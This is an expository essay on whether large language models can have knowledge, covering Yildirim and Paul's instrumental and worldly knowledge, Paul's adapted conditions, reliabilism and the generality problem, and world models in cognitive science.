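# Instrumental and worldly knowledge: whether language models can know things by virtue of what they can do

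## What it means to say that a language model knows something

People often say that a chatbot knows things, such as the capital of Germany, the rules of chess, or where the garden is. Whether such remarks are true, and what would make them true, is a question for epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge) and cognitive science. The question concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The present debate began when the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, both at Yale University, asked in *From task structures to world models* (2023) in what sense such a model has knowledge.

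A guest asks the chatbot on a hotel's website where the garden is, and it correctly replies that the garden is behind the house, through the dining room. She tells a friend that the chatbot knows where the garden is. She may mean only that anyone who asks will get the right answer. Or she may mean, more strongly, that the software contains something like a plan of the building and could direct her through the kitchen if the dining room were closed. Perhaps she is speaking loosely, as drivers do when they say the satnav thinks they are on another road, and would agree if pressed that only the hotel's staff know anything. Or she may have no view about the software's insides, but find that treating it as knowing the hotel is the best way to predict its replies. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have defended versions of all four views.

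Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) complain in *Defining Knowledge* that computer scientists use the word "knowledge" haphazardly, as when they write of the knowledge that models "encode" or of their "knowledge gaps". Under one common test, a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". But a model may answer Berlin there and Hamburg when the question is worded slightly differently. The test can't settle whether such a model knows the capital of Germany, because it isn't based on a definition of knowledge.

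### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, developers run it over text whose continuation they already have, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. If x₁, …, xₙ are the tokens of a text, training lowers the average of

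−log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

a quantity that is near zero when the model gave the actual next token a probability close to one, and grows as that probability shrinks. Nobody enters facts one by one. If the weights come to favour "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is", that is because doing so made the network better at predicting what people had written.

This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 survey by more than 100 experts. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

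Developers therefore train the model further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it instructions together with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they reward the outputs that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they reward outputs that pass a check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem or a program that runs correctly. Pre-training favours likely text, whether or not it is true, and people sometimes prefer a wrong answer. Only verifiable rewards directly reward correctness, and they work best where a computer can check the output.

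When Yildirim and Paul wrote, they could describe language models as learning purely from text, but this is no longer true. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, could also process images and audio. Developers also build models into agents, which pursue a goal by using tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's own interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components.

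A chatbot that fetches a hotel's floor plan from the web before replying may give a guest the same answer as one that replies from its weights alone. Anyone who says that "the chatbot" knows the answer should therefore be ready to say whether they mean the model or the system.

### The ordinary analysis of knowledge

Epistemologists mostly study propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is the case. A proposition is what a declarative sentence states, and the standard form is "S knows that p", where S is the knower and p the proposition. Other ways of talking about knowledge reduce to this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), which Jonathan Ichikawa revised in January 2026, explains that a person knows whether the shop is open, or who won the election, by knowing the proposition that answers the question. Likewise, the guest who says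 that the chatbot knows where the garden is credits it with knowing that the garden is behind the house.

On the traditional analysis, S knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true;
2. S believes that p;
3. S is justified in believing that p.

The truth condition causes the least trouble. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody can know that it is, however sure they feel.

Belief here means outright belief, which is close to having settled the question, and not just thinking p fairly likely. This condition is hard to apply to language models, because they assign probabilities to tokens and it is disputable whether anything in them deserves to be called a belief. It can be hard to apply to people too. The philosopher Colin Radford described Albert, who thinks he is guessing when he says in a history quiz that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He is right, and he gets most of the other questions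 right, so he evidently learned the material once and has retained it. Radford concluded in 1966 that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some critics reply that Albert has a tacit belief, and others that he is too unsure to know.

The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. Someone who feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if she turns out to be right. Philosophers have long disagreed about what justification is. Internalists hold that it depends wholly on states internal to the subject, such as her evidence, while externalists hold that facts outside her can also matter. The best-known externalist account is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs. Some reliabilists drop the word "justified" and require reliability instead.

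The reliability of a process is the share of its answers that are true over a given range of questions and conditions, so a claim of reliability has to state the range. The hotel's chatbot might be reliable about the ground floor but not the attic. Fred Dretske, an early defender of reliabilism, thought it accounted better for knowledge in animals, which cannot cite their reasons. Because it doesn't require a knower to cite reasons, reliabilism is also the most convenient account for anyone who wants to credit a machine with knowledge, although the machine must still meet the belief condition.

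In 1963 Edmund Gettier convinced most philosophers that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Bertrand Russell had an older, simpler example. Someone looks at a stopped clock at a moment when its hands happen to be right. Her belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right and she has no reason to distrust this one. Yet she does not know what time it is, because she is right by luck. Replacing justification with reliability does not obviously help, since reading the time off a clock is a generally reliable method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many of the standard counterexamples also count against simple reliabilism, and that no analysis of knowledge has won wide acceptance. So a correct answer from a generally reliable source may still fall short of knowledge, and a high test score does not by itself show which correct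 answers were luck.

Some philosophers recognise a weaker everyday sense of "know" that requires only true belief. John Hawthorne gives the example of a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. It seems enough to count the students who answer "Vienna", regardless of how they arrived at the answer. The fill-in-the-blank test for language models resembles this count. Most epistemologists who accept the weak sense think there is also a stronger one, and they try to analyse the stronger one.

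### Knowing that and knowing how

A person can know facts, such as that Ithaca is in New York State, and can also know how to do things, such as play the piano or make a pie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* traces the modern discussion of this difference to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which argues that the two are distinct kinds of knowledge. According to Stanley and Williamson's summary of his view in *Knowing How* (2001), knowing how is an ability, made up of dispositions to act in certain ways, whereas knowing that is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to distinguish them.

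Language models don't fit neatly into the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. A model can answer questions about Germany, which suggests knowing how, but its answers state facts. Yildirim and Paul deliberately combine the two. They use "instrumental knowledge" to mean knowledge of true propositions that a system has by virtue of its abilities.

### Representations that preserve structure

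When a chatbot gives directions to the garden, some mechanism inside it produces them, and that mechanism may or may not include a representation of the hotel. A representation is something that stands in for something else. Mueller and Palmer, in *Blueprints of the Mind*, a course from the University of Basel, use the example of a mark on the wall that stands in for a child's height. Parents can compare last year's mark with the child's height now to see how much the child has grown.

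Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* describes a structural representation as one whose structure mirrors the structure of what it represents. In a hotel's floor plan, for example, each room corresponds to a shape, and where two rooms share a door, their shapes share a gap in a line. The written sentence "The garden is behind the house" also carries information about a place, but its words are not arranged as the garden and house are.

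More exactly, let f map each room to its shape on the plan. Let R be a relation among rooms, here "has a door to", and R* the matching relation among shapes, "shares a gap with". The mapping preserves structure, or is homomorphic, if f(a) stands in R* to f(b) whenever room a stands in R to room b. For finding one's way, the converse must also hold, so that shapes share a gap only where the rooms have a door between them. Without this condition, a scribble in which every shape opened onto every other would meet the definition, even though it would show doors that don't exist. A mapping can also preserve some relations and ignore the rest. The plan leaves out the wallpaper, for example, because guests don't need it to find their way.

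Such a mapping is useful because, as Swoyer (1991) stresses in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning*, shared structure lets people draw conclusions about a thing by reasoning about its representation. If the dining room is shut, the guest can see from the plan that the kitchen also opens onto the garden and go that way, though nobody told her about the route. A guest who had only memorised "through the dining room" could not work out another route.

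A floor plan, however, does not show what would happen if a builder removed a supporting wall. Cognitive scientists use the term "world model" for an inner representation that also preserves causal structure, such as how objects move when pushed. Yildirim and Paul hold that people's ordinary knowledge of the world draws on such models.

### What a system can do, or what makes it able

Suppose the hotel tries out two chatbots. One looks up its replies in a very long list of questions and answers written by the staff, and the other works them out from an internal plan. Both give the same reply to every question on the list. The central question in the debate is whether knowledge depends on what a system can do or on what inside the system makes it able to do it. On the first view, the two chatbots know equally much about the listed questions. On the second, they may differ in what they know,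 even though their replies are the same.

Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It correctly chose the ball on the box every time. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. Changing the nouns should not affect anyone who answers by picturing the objects. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may instead have compared how plausible the two phrases were, given how often such words occur together. The trial shows why one correct answer does not settle whether a model knows the answer, though ten runs of each wording on one model from 2023 are weak evidence and don't show how later models would answer.

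Yildirim and Paul posted their preprint in September 2023 and published the article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2024. The same journal published a critical letter and their reply that year, and Paul set out a longer account of her own in January 2026.

Yildirim and Paul hold that language models have instrumental knowledge because they can answer a wide range of questions well. They use the term "worldly knowledge" only for what a subject knows by using a world model to understand a proposition as a claim about real things, and they think language models may have a limited amount of it. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reply in their 2024 letter, *LLMs don’t know anything*, that a language model is a tool like a map or an abacus, and that only the people who make and use it have knowledge. Interpretationists, who follow the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system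 has beliefs and knowledge if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

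## Knowledge as reliable ability

For Yildirim and Paul, a language model needs two kinds of ability to have instrumental knowledge. It must be able to perform tasks across a wide range of domains, including answering questions in ordinary language, and it must be able to come up with the particular proposition when prompted. So a model has instrumental knowledge that a ball balances more easily on a box than a box does on a ball if it can infer this in reply to a question and also has the broader abilities. A talking doll whose only sentence is "Paris is the capital of France" has no instrumental knowledge, because it can do nothing else.

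Yildirim and Paul require only that the model's answers be "often approximately truth-preserving and relevant" over a suitably wide range of prompts. This standard applies to the system as a whole. It leaves open how dependable the model must be about one proposition before it counts as knowing that proposition, and they list formalising instrumental knowledge among their outstanding questions.

### How predicting text produces abilities

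Yildirim and Paul explain how a base model can summarise or translate without separate exercises in either, using a suggestion that Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI made in 2019. The internet is full of unlabelled examples of such tasks. A long post may end with "TL;DR" (short for "too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary, and an English sentence may appear next to its French version. A network predicting the words after "TL;DR" will do better if it recognises that a summary comes next, and better still if it can produce one.

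Task structure is what a stretch of text implies about the job to be done. On this hypothesis, the model infers the task from the text so far and conditions its predictions on that task. One way to write this down is to let c be the text so far, w a possible next word and k a task:

P(w | c) = Σₖ P(k | c) × P(w | c, k).

The first term on the right is how strongly the text indicates task k, and the second is how likely the word is if k is the task. After "TL;DR", nearly all the probability falls on summarising, so the words of a good summary become likely. A network need not calculate this sum explicitly, but it has to do something with a similar effect to predict such text well.

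In-context learning is good evidence that models do infer tasks. A user types a few example inputs with the right outputs, then a new input, and the model supplies the missing output. Its weights don't change, so it must be getting the task from the prompt. Base models can do this too, which counts against the suspicion that any ability beyond producing grammatical text comes only from fine-tuning. Yildirim and Paul also argue against this suspicion on the grounds that fine-tuning adapts only certain output stages of a network and leaves most of its weights frozen. This argument is weaker, since some fine-tuning methods work that way but others adjust every weight.

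These abilities go beyond what the cognitive scientist Kyle Mahowald and colleagues call formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical regularities. But they need not amount to worldly knowledge, which draws on a world model. Yildirim and Paul give the example of machine translation, where most progress has come from better statistics and very little from explicit analysis of what sentences mean. A language model could learn how Japanese words, phrases and paragraphs pair up with English ones, and translate a sentence about a garden without representing gardens. This is easier to accept under theories that define a word's meaning directly by its relations to other words and only indirectly by its connection to things.

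Yildirim and Paul call this picture of translation plausible, but do not claim to have shown that models work this way. Some sentences are hard to translate without knowing about objects. To put "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too big" into French, a translator has to choose between a masculine and a feminine pronoun depending on whether the vase or the box was too big. Statistics about words may often be enough to choose correctly, but the example shows that translation isn't a clear example of ability without knowledge of the world.

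### From a set of abilities to an instrument

In their preprint's abstract, Yildirim and Paul describe instrumental knowledge as "knowledge defined by a certain set of abilities". In the published abstract, they changed this to "knowledge gained by using next-word generation as an instrument". The two wordings suggest different views of how abilities relate to knowledge.

If abilities define a model's knowledge, then a full description of what the model can do is also a full description of what it knows. If the model gains knowledge by using an instrument, the instrument is only a means. A nurse learns a patient's temperature by using a thermometer, but her knowledge of the temperature is different from her skill with thermometers. The published wording therefore leaves open what a model's knowledge consists of.

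It also raises the question of who is using the instrument. When the nurse uses the thermometer, the thermometer itself knows nothing. With a chatbot, the user of next-word generation might be either the model or the person typing the question. Yildirim and Paul mean the model. Goddu and colleagues think that Yildirim and Paul misuse the word "instrumental", and object that this treats language models as agents.

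The published wording is also narrower in one way. A chatbot that looks up a garden on the web gets its answer through a search engine as well as through next-word generation. A defender could say that the chatbot is using one instrument to operate another, since it sends its request to the search engine by generating text. But then much of what makes the answer dependable lies outside the model.

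### Paul's three conditions

In January 2026, Paul kept the idea of an instrument and explained more about what using one involves. Her example is a television remote. To switch to the news, a viewer has to be able to pick the right button, but she doesn't need to know about infrared signals or how the television decodes them.

Following the epistemologist Ernest Sosa, Paul also treats language as an instrument. People use sentences to get things done, such as directing a visitor to a garden, though most could not explain how grammar works. Language models also produce sentences that get things done, and Paul proposes that they can know things by doing so. She adapts the three traditional conditions on knowledge to these models, using the proposition that Koraku-en Garden is in Okayama, a city in western Japan, as her example.

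The truth condition stays as it was. The garden is in Okayama, and nothing about the model bears on that.

Paul changes the belief condition most, replacing ordinary belief with instrumental belief, a state that guides a system so that it can use an instrument to perform a well-defined task. Here the task is to answer a question about where the garden is, and the instrument is language. The belief is whatever state of the network leads it to write "Okayama". The model doesn't have to feel sure, or to have considered the question and settled it. Albert, the quiz contestant who thinks he is guessing, would have an instrumental belief about the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, because something he retains from his lessons guides his answer. Because an instrumental belief must guide the system, Paul also distances herself from interpretationism, which holds that a model has a belief if attributing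 it explains the model's behaviour well.

This definition has to allow for false beliefs, or the truth condition would be redundant. A model that places the garden in Kyoto is still using language to answer the question, but badly. It is harder to say what makes a given state a belief about this particular garden. Suppose one set of weights helps a model locate every famous garden in Japan. The same weights then lead it to answer "Okayama" when asked about Koraku-en and "Kanazawa" when asked about Kenroku-en. A defender of the definition could answer that the belief includes the network activity that each question triggers, which differs between the two. Researchers would have to check this claim about the inside of the network.

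Paul sides with the reliabilists on the justification condition. She requires that the system be reliable in a context, but it does not need to be able to cite an atlas or give any other reason.

### Why consciousness is not required

None of these conditions requires experience. A state can guide a system's use of language, and the system's answers can be reliable, whether or not the system has experiences. The guiding state also does not have to resemble what goes on in a person who knows the same fact. A visitor to Okayama may remember the garden's lawns or picture its place on a map. A language model may have no such memory or image and still meet all three conditions, just as someone can use a remote without picturing its circuits.

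Many people would say that this is no longer what they mean by knowledge. Paul answers that she is doing conceptual engineering, which means redesigning a concept to serve some purpose rather than describing the concept people already have. Yildirim and Paul had already written of a "Kuhnian moment", after the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, meaning a revolution in what people take knowledge to involve. There is good reason to consider such a redesign, because people have not needed the everyday word "know" to distinguish the ability to answer questions about a place from perception, memory and some grasp of what places are. In people, these usually come together. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, similarly observes that language models separate things that human life normally bundles together.

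Because the proposal is presented as conceptual engineering, nobody can refute it merely by pointing out that English speakers would hesitate to apply "know" to such a system. But a redesigned concept has to be useful, and a critic can ask what "instrumental knowledge" adds to "reliable ability to answer". One answer is that people use "know" to pick out whom to ask, and they now ask machines many of their questions. A concept that marks which machines to ask, and about what, would be useful, though less so if it encouraged people to assume that the machine also understands its answers.

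The redesigned concept must also exclude some reliable systems. A thermostat responds reliably to the temperature of a room, but few people would want to say that it knows the temperature. Paul excludes it because it lacks flexibility. On her view, a thermostat knows nothing, while a language model can have instrumental knowledge. A person can also use instruments she does not understand, such as the remote, but she has worldly knowledge as well.

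### False answers

Paul offers her conditions as necessary for instrumental knowledge but does not claim that they are sufficient. They can therefore show that a thermostat lacks it, but they cannot by themselves show that a language model has it. A model might meet all of them and still be right by luck, a problem that other reliabilist accounts also face. If a model does meet them, however, several familiar reasons for denying that it has knowledge do not apply to this kind of knowledge.

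Whether language models meet the reliability condition is partly an empirical question. They sometimes hallucinate, stating falsehoods as fluently as facts, such as events that never happened or books that nobody wrote. If a model did this often enough, even its correct answers would not count as knowledge.

Recent models do much better than this worry might suggest, though they are far from perfect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall across economically relevant fields. In its latest results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes first, with 79% of questions right and an index score of 67. On this index, a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged (Artificial Analysis, 2025). These figures imply that the model got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined about 9%, so about 87% of the answers it gave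 were right.

A model can raise the share of its answers that are true without learning anything. If Claude Fable 5.2 had declined half the questions it got wrong, about 93% of its answers would have been true. This seems a fair way to become more reliable, since people who admit when they don't know are more reliable informants. But anyone who calls a model reliable should say whether they are counting all the questions or only those it answered.

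Such figures have a more basic limitation as evidence about whether a model knows where Koraku-en is, because *AA-Omniscience* covers many subjects. A mistake about tax law, for example, may have little to do with gardens. It counts against the answer "Okayama" only if the same process produced both the mistake and the answer.

### Which questions count

Philosophers encountered this difficulty, known as the generality problem, in human knowledge long before language models. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman called Smith who sees a nearby maple tree through a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that it is there. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain that produced this belief happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a repeatable type of process can be reliable, and Smith's belief came from many types at once,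 including seeing, seeing in daylight and judging a tree's species by its leaves. Some of these types produce true beliefs more often than others. Until reliabilists say which type counts, their theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

When we measure a language model's reliability, the problem is which class of questions to count. Suppose a model correctly answers "Okayama" when asked where Koraku-en is, and that knowledge requires at least 90% reliability. The threshold and the figures below are invented. Each class contains the one above it.

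| Class of questions | Questions | True answers | Reliability | Reliable enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is Koraku-en? | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Where is this famous Japanese garden? | 50 | 48 | 96% | Yes |
| Where is this Japanese garden? | 400 | 260 | 65% | No |
| Where is this place in Japan? | 5,000 | 4,600 | 92% | Yes |
| Any factual question about Japan | 20,000 | 15,000 | 75% | No |

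Whether the answer meets the threshold changes three times as the class widens, even though the model, its answer and the garden are the same in every row. Paul requires that the model be reliable in a context, but we can't tell whether it is until someone specifies which of these classes the context corresponds to.

A useful class must include questions with different true answers. If the class contains only one question, any true answer is 100% reliable, including a lucky guess. Asking about the same garden in twenty different wordings would not be enough either. A model that answers "Okayama" whenever anyone asks about a famous Japanese garden would get Koraku-en right in every wording, but it would also place Kenroku-en, which is in Kanazawa, and Kairaku-en, which is in Mito, in Okayama. It is right about Koraku-en by luck, like Russell's stopped clock.

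A defender of the model also cannot pick whichever type gives the verdict that seems right. Conee and Feldman require a general rule for choosing the type, and compare picking types case by case to explaining why horses win races by saying that each winner was "the suitable type" of horse. The rule must also give plausible verdicts, and it must not be another theory of justification in disguise. A rule that counted only "answers based on adequate evidence" would fail this last requirement, because the quality of the evidence alone would then determine whether an answer was justified.

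Perhaps the person who says that the model knows something determines the class. The philosopher Mark Heller proposed something like this for human knowledge, and Conee and Feldman agree that it sometimes works. A man who lists three ways to start his old car, and then calls the one he has just used reliable, has made clear which type he means. But people who say that someone knows something have usually said nothing about processes, and may not have thought about any. They can also be wrong about the process. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in bad light and concludes that Smith doesn't know what it is, when in fact Smith recognised its song.

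A user can make the same mistake about a chatbot by thinking that it recalled the garden's location from its training when it had just looked it up. Reynolds proposes to assess an "arrangement", meaning a language model together with the prompts, records, tools and checkers that are active for a given task. The boundary is causal, so a correct atlas that cannot influence the answer lies outside the arrangement. He imagines the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" coming from a calibrated laboratory test and also from a model that writes it because such numbers suit that sort of text. The sentence may be true both times, but only the laboratory has logs and standards that could expose an error. Reynolds' proposal helps to settle which system produced an answer, but the question of which class to count remains.

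The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes several attempts to make the problem less serious. One is to argue that rival theories face it too. The philosopher Juan Comesaña points out that every theory of justified belief has to explain what it is for a belief to be based on evidence, and he thinks this explanation runs into much the same trouble. Even if he is right, we still wouldn't know whether the garden answer is reliable. Alvin Goldman, who founded process reliabilism, gives the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can see that she has a reliable way of shooting without being able to describe it in detail. In the same way, a guest who has often had good directions from a chatbot may reasonably trust it. But Henry has watched Geraldine take the same kind of shot again and again, whereas what counts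 as the same kind of question differs from one row of the table to the next.

### Letting the task and the mechanism choose

Paul's belief condition already mentions a well-defined task, which helps her decide which track record matters in a way that isn't available to a reliabilist about human eyesight. If the model takes its task to be saying where a place is, its record on place questions should count, and its record on Japanese poetry shouldn't. This rules out the last row of the table but doesn't decide among the others, since "say where this garden is" and "say where this place is" are both reasonable descriptions of the task.

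A defender of reliabilism can adopt Lyons's proposal, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, that the workings of the mind determine which type a process belongs to. Processes that use different algorithms, or step-by-step procedures for getting from inputs to outputs, belong to different types. For example, looking up the product of two numbers in a large table and adding one number to itself repeatedly are different types of process, even though they give the same products. However, no psychologist thinks that people use one visual process to recognise ukuleles and another to recognise candles, so a reliabilist should not count these as separate types.

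Lyons adds parameters, by which he means general variables that affect processing across a wide range of inputs. (These are not the weights of a network, which computer scientists also call parameters.) His examples for people include attention, mood and how strongly one feels that one knows something. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if the same algorithm produced them with the same parameter values.

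This could explain the odd pattern in the invented model's table. Suppose researchers looked inside the model and found that it locates gardens, stations and castles by the same procedure, but that the procedure works differently for familiar and unfamiliar names. Gardens would then not be a separate class. The model does badly on the 400 gardens because most of them are small and people have written little about them. We would instead compare Koraku-en with all the places in Japan that are about as familiar to the model, whether or not they are gardens. If the model located 970 of 1,000 such places correctly, its reliability would be 97%, and its answer about Koraku-en would pass.

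I think research, rather than intuition, should settle this question, which is the main attraction of Lyons' proposal.

Lyons' view is a problem for anyone who wants knowledge to depend only on what a system can do. One of the hotel's two chatbots has a list of answers and the other has an internal plan, so they use different algorithms. On Lyons' view, their replies therefore come from different types of process, which may differ in reliability even if the replies are word for word the same. To find out how reliable an ability is, one would have to look at what produces it.

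Lyons also sets aside the related problem of how to choose the environment in which a process has to be reliable. Time is part of this problem. The philosopher Matthew Frise, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, observes that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another, as weather forecasting is now compared with twenty years ago. A language model with fixed weights and no web access becomes less reliable over time. Its answers about who runs the city will go out of date, though its answer about Koraku-en will stay true as long as the garden remains where it is.

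### Flexibility

Without the requirement of flexibility, a thermostat would come close to meeting Paul's conditions. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heating. The bend is a state that reliably guides the device in a well-defined task. Thermostats are therefore excluded mainly by the flexibility requirement, so it matters whether flexibility has a definite threshold or is only a matter of degree.

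If flexibility means the number of different things a system can do, it comes in degrees. A programmable thermostat can adjust for the time of day and the weather forecast. A pocket calculator can do a vast number of sums but nothing else. A satnav can find a route between almost any two addresses and change it when a road closes. Language models can do far more than any of these, but there is no obvious point in this series where knowledge begins.

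Task structure distinguishes language models from calculators more sharply. A language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which a calculator cannot do. But if knowledge requires this flexibility, a language model could know where Koraku-en is while a satnav could not, even if the satnav is more reliable about the location, because the model can also write limericks and summarise contracts. It is hard to see why those abilities should affect whether a system knows where a garden is.

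A defender of Paul's view would do better to ask how flexibly a system can use the particular fact. A satnav can use the garden's location to plan a route. A language model may also be able to use it to suggest a nearby airport or correct someone who thinks the garden is in Tokyo. But a model that correctly completes "Koraku-en is in" and then plans the visitor's train journey to Kyoto can use the fact for only one purpose, however versatile it is otherwise.

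Understood this way, flexibility is relevant to knowing the fact, but it is again a matter of degree. It can also conflict with reliability, since each additional use of the fact is another chance to make a mistake. A vague boundary is not a serious objection in itself, and Conee and Feldman accept that claims about justification may be vague. But the thermostat still has some flexibility, though very little, so Paul would need a further reason to say that it knows nothing at all.

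## Knowledge as the use of a world model

People can use a single fact, such as where Koraku-en is, for many different purposes. Many cognitive scientists explain this by supposing that people have models of the world in their heads and consult them as needed. Yildirim and Paul build their definition of worldly knowledge on this idea by requiring the subject to use her world model to grasp a proposition. They think that much of people's ordinary factual knowledge is worldly, and that philosophers who analyse "S knows that p" have had this kind of knowledge in mind.

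### Simulating objects and people

People can tell at a glance whether a stack of dishes will topple or a branch will bear a child's weight. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) attributes such judgments to an "intuitive physics engine", a mental mechanism that resembles the physics software in video games. That software tracks each object's position, shape and weight, and calculates moment by moment how forces will move it.

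People can't see positions exactly or weigh things by eye, so the mental version has to be approximate and probabilistic. Someone looking at the dishes would start from a rough estimate of where each one is, run the scene forward, and repeat this from slightly different estimates. If the stack fell in seven runs out of ten, she would judge that it will probably fall. Battaglia and colleagues fitted one such model to people's judgments in five tasks, and it also reproduced several of their illusions and biases. The biases are useful evidence because someone who calculated the physics exactly would not have them.

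Psychologists still disagree about how much people rely on simulation. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) points out that people might do as well with rules general enough to cover many kinds of scene. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (2025) says recent experiments suggest that people use quick, fairly inflexible shortcuts that are good enough for the task. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* (2019), by Bates, Yildirim and colleagues, found simulation a promising account of how people predict liquid flow, but asked whether people switch to qualitative reasoning when simulating becomes too demanding.

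This disagreement affects what counts as worldly knowledge. Suppose someone judges that the dishes will topple because she has learned that tall, crooked stacks usually do. She has applied a rule about how stacks look, without simulating any forces. If such a rule doesn't count as a world model, she lacks worldly knowledge of something she plainly knows. If it does count, a language model could meet the requirement more easily than Yildirim and Paul suggest.

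People also have models of each other. A man opens the biscuit tin, looks inside and goes out to the shop. An onlooker infers that he wanted a biscuit and had thought there were some in the tin. Cognitive scientists describe this as running a model of a person backwards. The model predicts what someone with certain beliefs and desires would do, and the onlooker looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain what he did. If b is a belief, d a desire and a an action, then

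P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d).

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with that belief and desire would act this way, and the second is the prior probability that he had them. The model is causal, so the onlooker can also use it to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, if someone had told the man that the tin was empty, he would have gone straight to the shop.

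### Cognitive maps

The psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the idea of a cognitive map, an inner representation of places and how they relate to each other. In 1946, he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a long path with several right-angled turns. They then blocked the path and opened 18 new ones fanning out from a central platform. One of these led almost straight to where the food had been. Of 53 rats, 19 (36%) chose this path, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Tolman concluded that the rats had learned a map of the area, not just a series of turns.

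The experiment became a classic, but later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce its result. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people from 13 published studies, including the original. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, they preferred the paths next to the one they had trained on. Tolman's team had left the six leftmost paths out of their count and let rats that chose one of them choose again. Duvelle and Grieves found no single difference that explains why Tolman's rats did so well.

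They still accept that animals have cognitive maps, because other behavioural experiments and brain recordings support the idea. Tolman may also have meant something different by "map" than psychologists do now. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that people badly distort Tolman's 1948 article on the subject when they read it in the light of later psychology.

The subjects in the failed replications may still have had a map. In a virtual version of the maze, people drew reasonably accurate plans whether or not they had taken the shortcut. Those who didn't take it seem to have known the layout without using that knowledge to choose a path.

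### What counts as a model

Yildirim and Paul take their notion of a structure-preserving representation from the cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam King. Gallistel (2017) calls it a "functioning homomorphism" in *Learning and Representation*. Operations on symbols in the brain must parallel processes in the world, and the animal must use this parallel when it acts.

His simplest example is dead reckoning, by which an animal keeps track of its position from its own movements. Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 5 metres east, 2 metres north and 3 metres west. Let f assign to each walk a pair of numbers, for metres east and metres north. If the ant makes one walk, w₁, and then another, w₂, the symbols preserve the structure of its journey because

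f(w₁ then w₂) = f(w₁) + f(w₂).

The sum for the whole journey is (5, 0) + (0, 2) + (−3, 0) = (2, 2). The ant has walked 10 metres but is only 2 metres east and 2 metres north of its nest, so it can go straight home by heading south-west for about 2.8 metres. If its nervous system keeps such a sum and uses it to set a course, the homomorphism is functioning. A biologist who wrote the same numbers in a notebook would also have a homomorphism, but it wouldn't guide the ant. Gallistel adds that the ant's memory must keep the sum from fading. If the sum shrank over time, the ant's brain would represent the ant as getting closer to home while it sat still.

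Philosophers who doubt that brains contain representations often complain that theories of representation count almost anything as one. As Artiga (2026) explains, defenders appeal to structural representations partly to answer this complaint. The complaint is hard to answer because even a thermostat seems to contain a structural representation. The order of the metal strip's bends matches the order of the temperatures, and the device uses the bend to control the heating. Gallistel could exclude the thermostat because it doesn't store symbols for later calculations.

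Yildirim and Paul are stricter and require a world model to capture a causal process in enough detail to simulate it, at least roughly. Nobody could use the bend in the strip to work out how fast the room would cool if someone opened a window. By this standard, the ant's running total is a very limited world model at best, because it records the ant's position but little about cause and effect.

### Two ways to answer the ball-and-box question

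Yildirim and Paul's question about the ball and the box shows how a world model could produce an answer. A ball on a level box touches it at a point directly below the ball's centre. This is still true if the ball rolls a little, so the ball stays up until it reaches the edge. When a box sits on a ball, the slightest push makes the ball roll, the box's centre of mass is no longer above the point of contact, and the box tips off. Someone who simulates these movements, even crudely, will see that the ball on the box is easier to balance, and will give the same answer about a sphere and a cube because the forces are the same.

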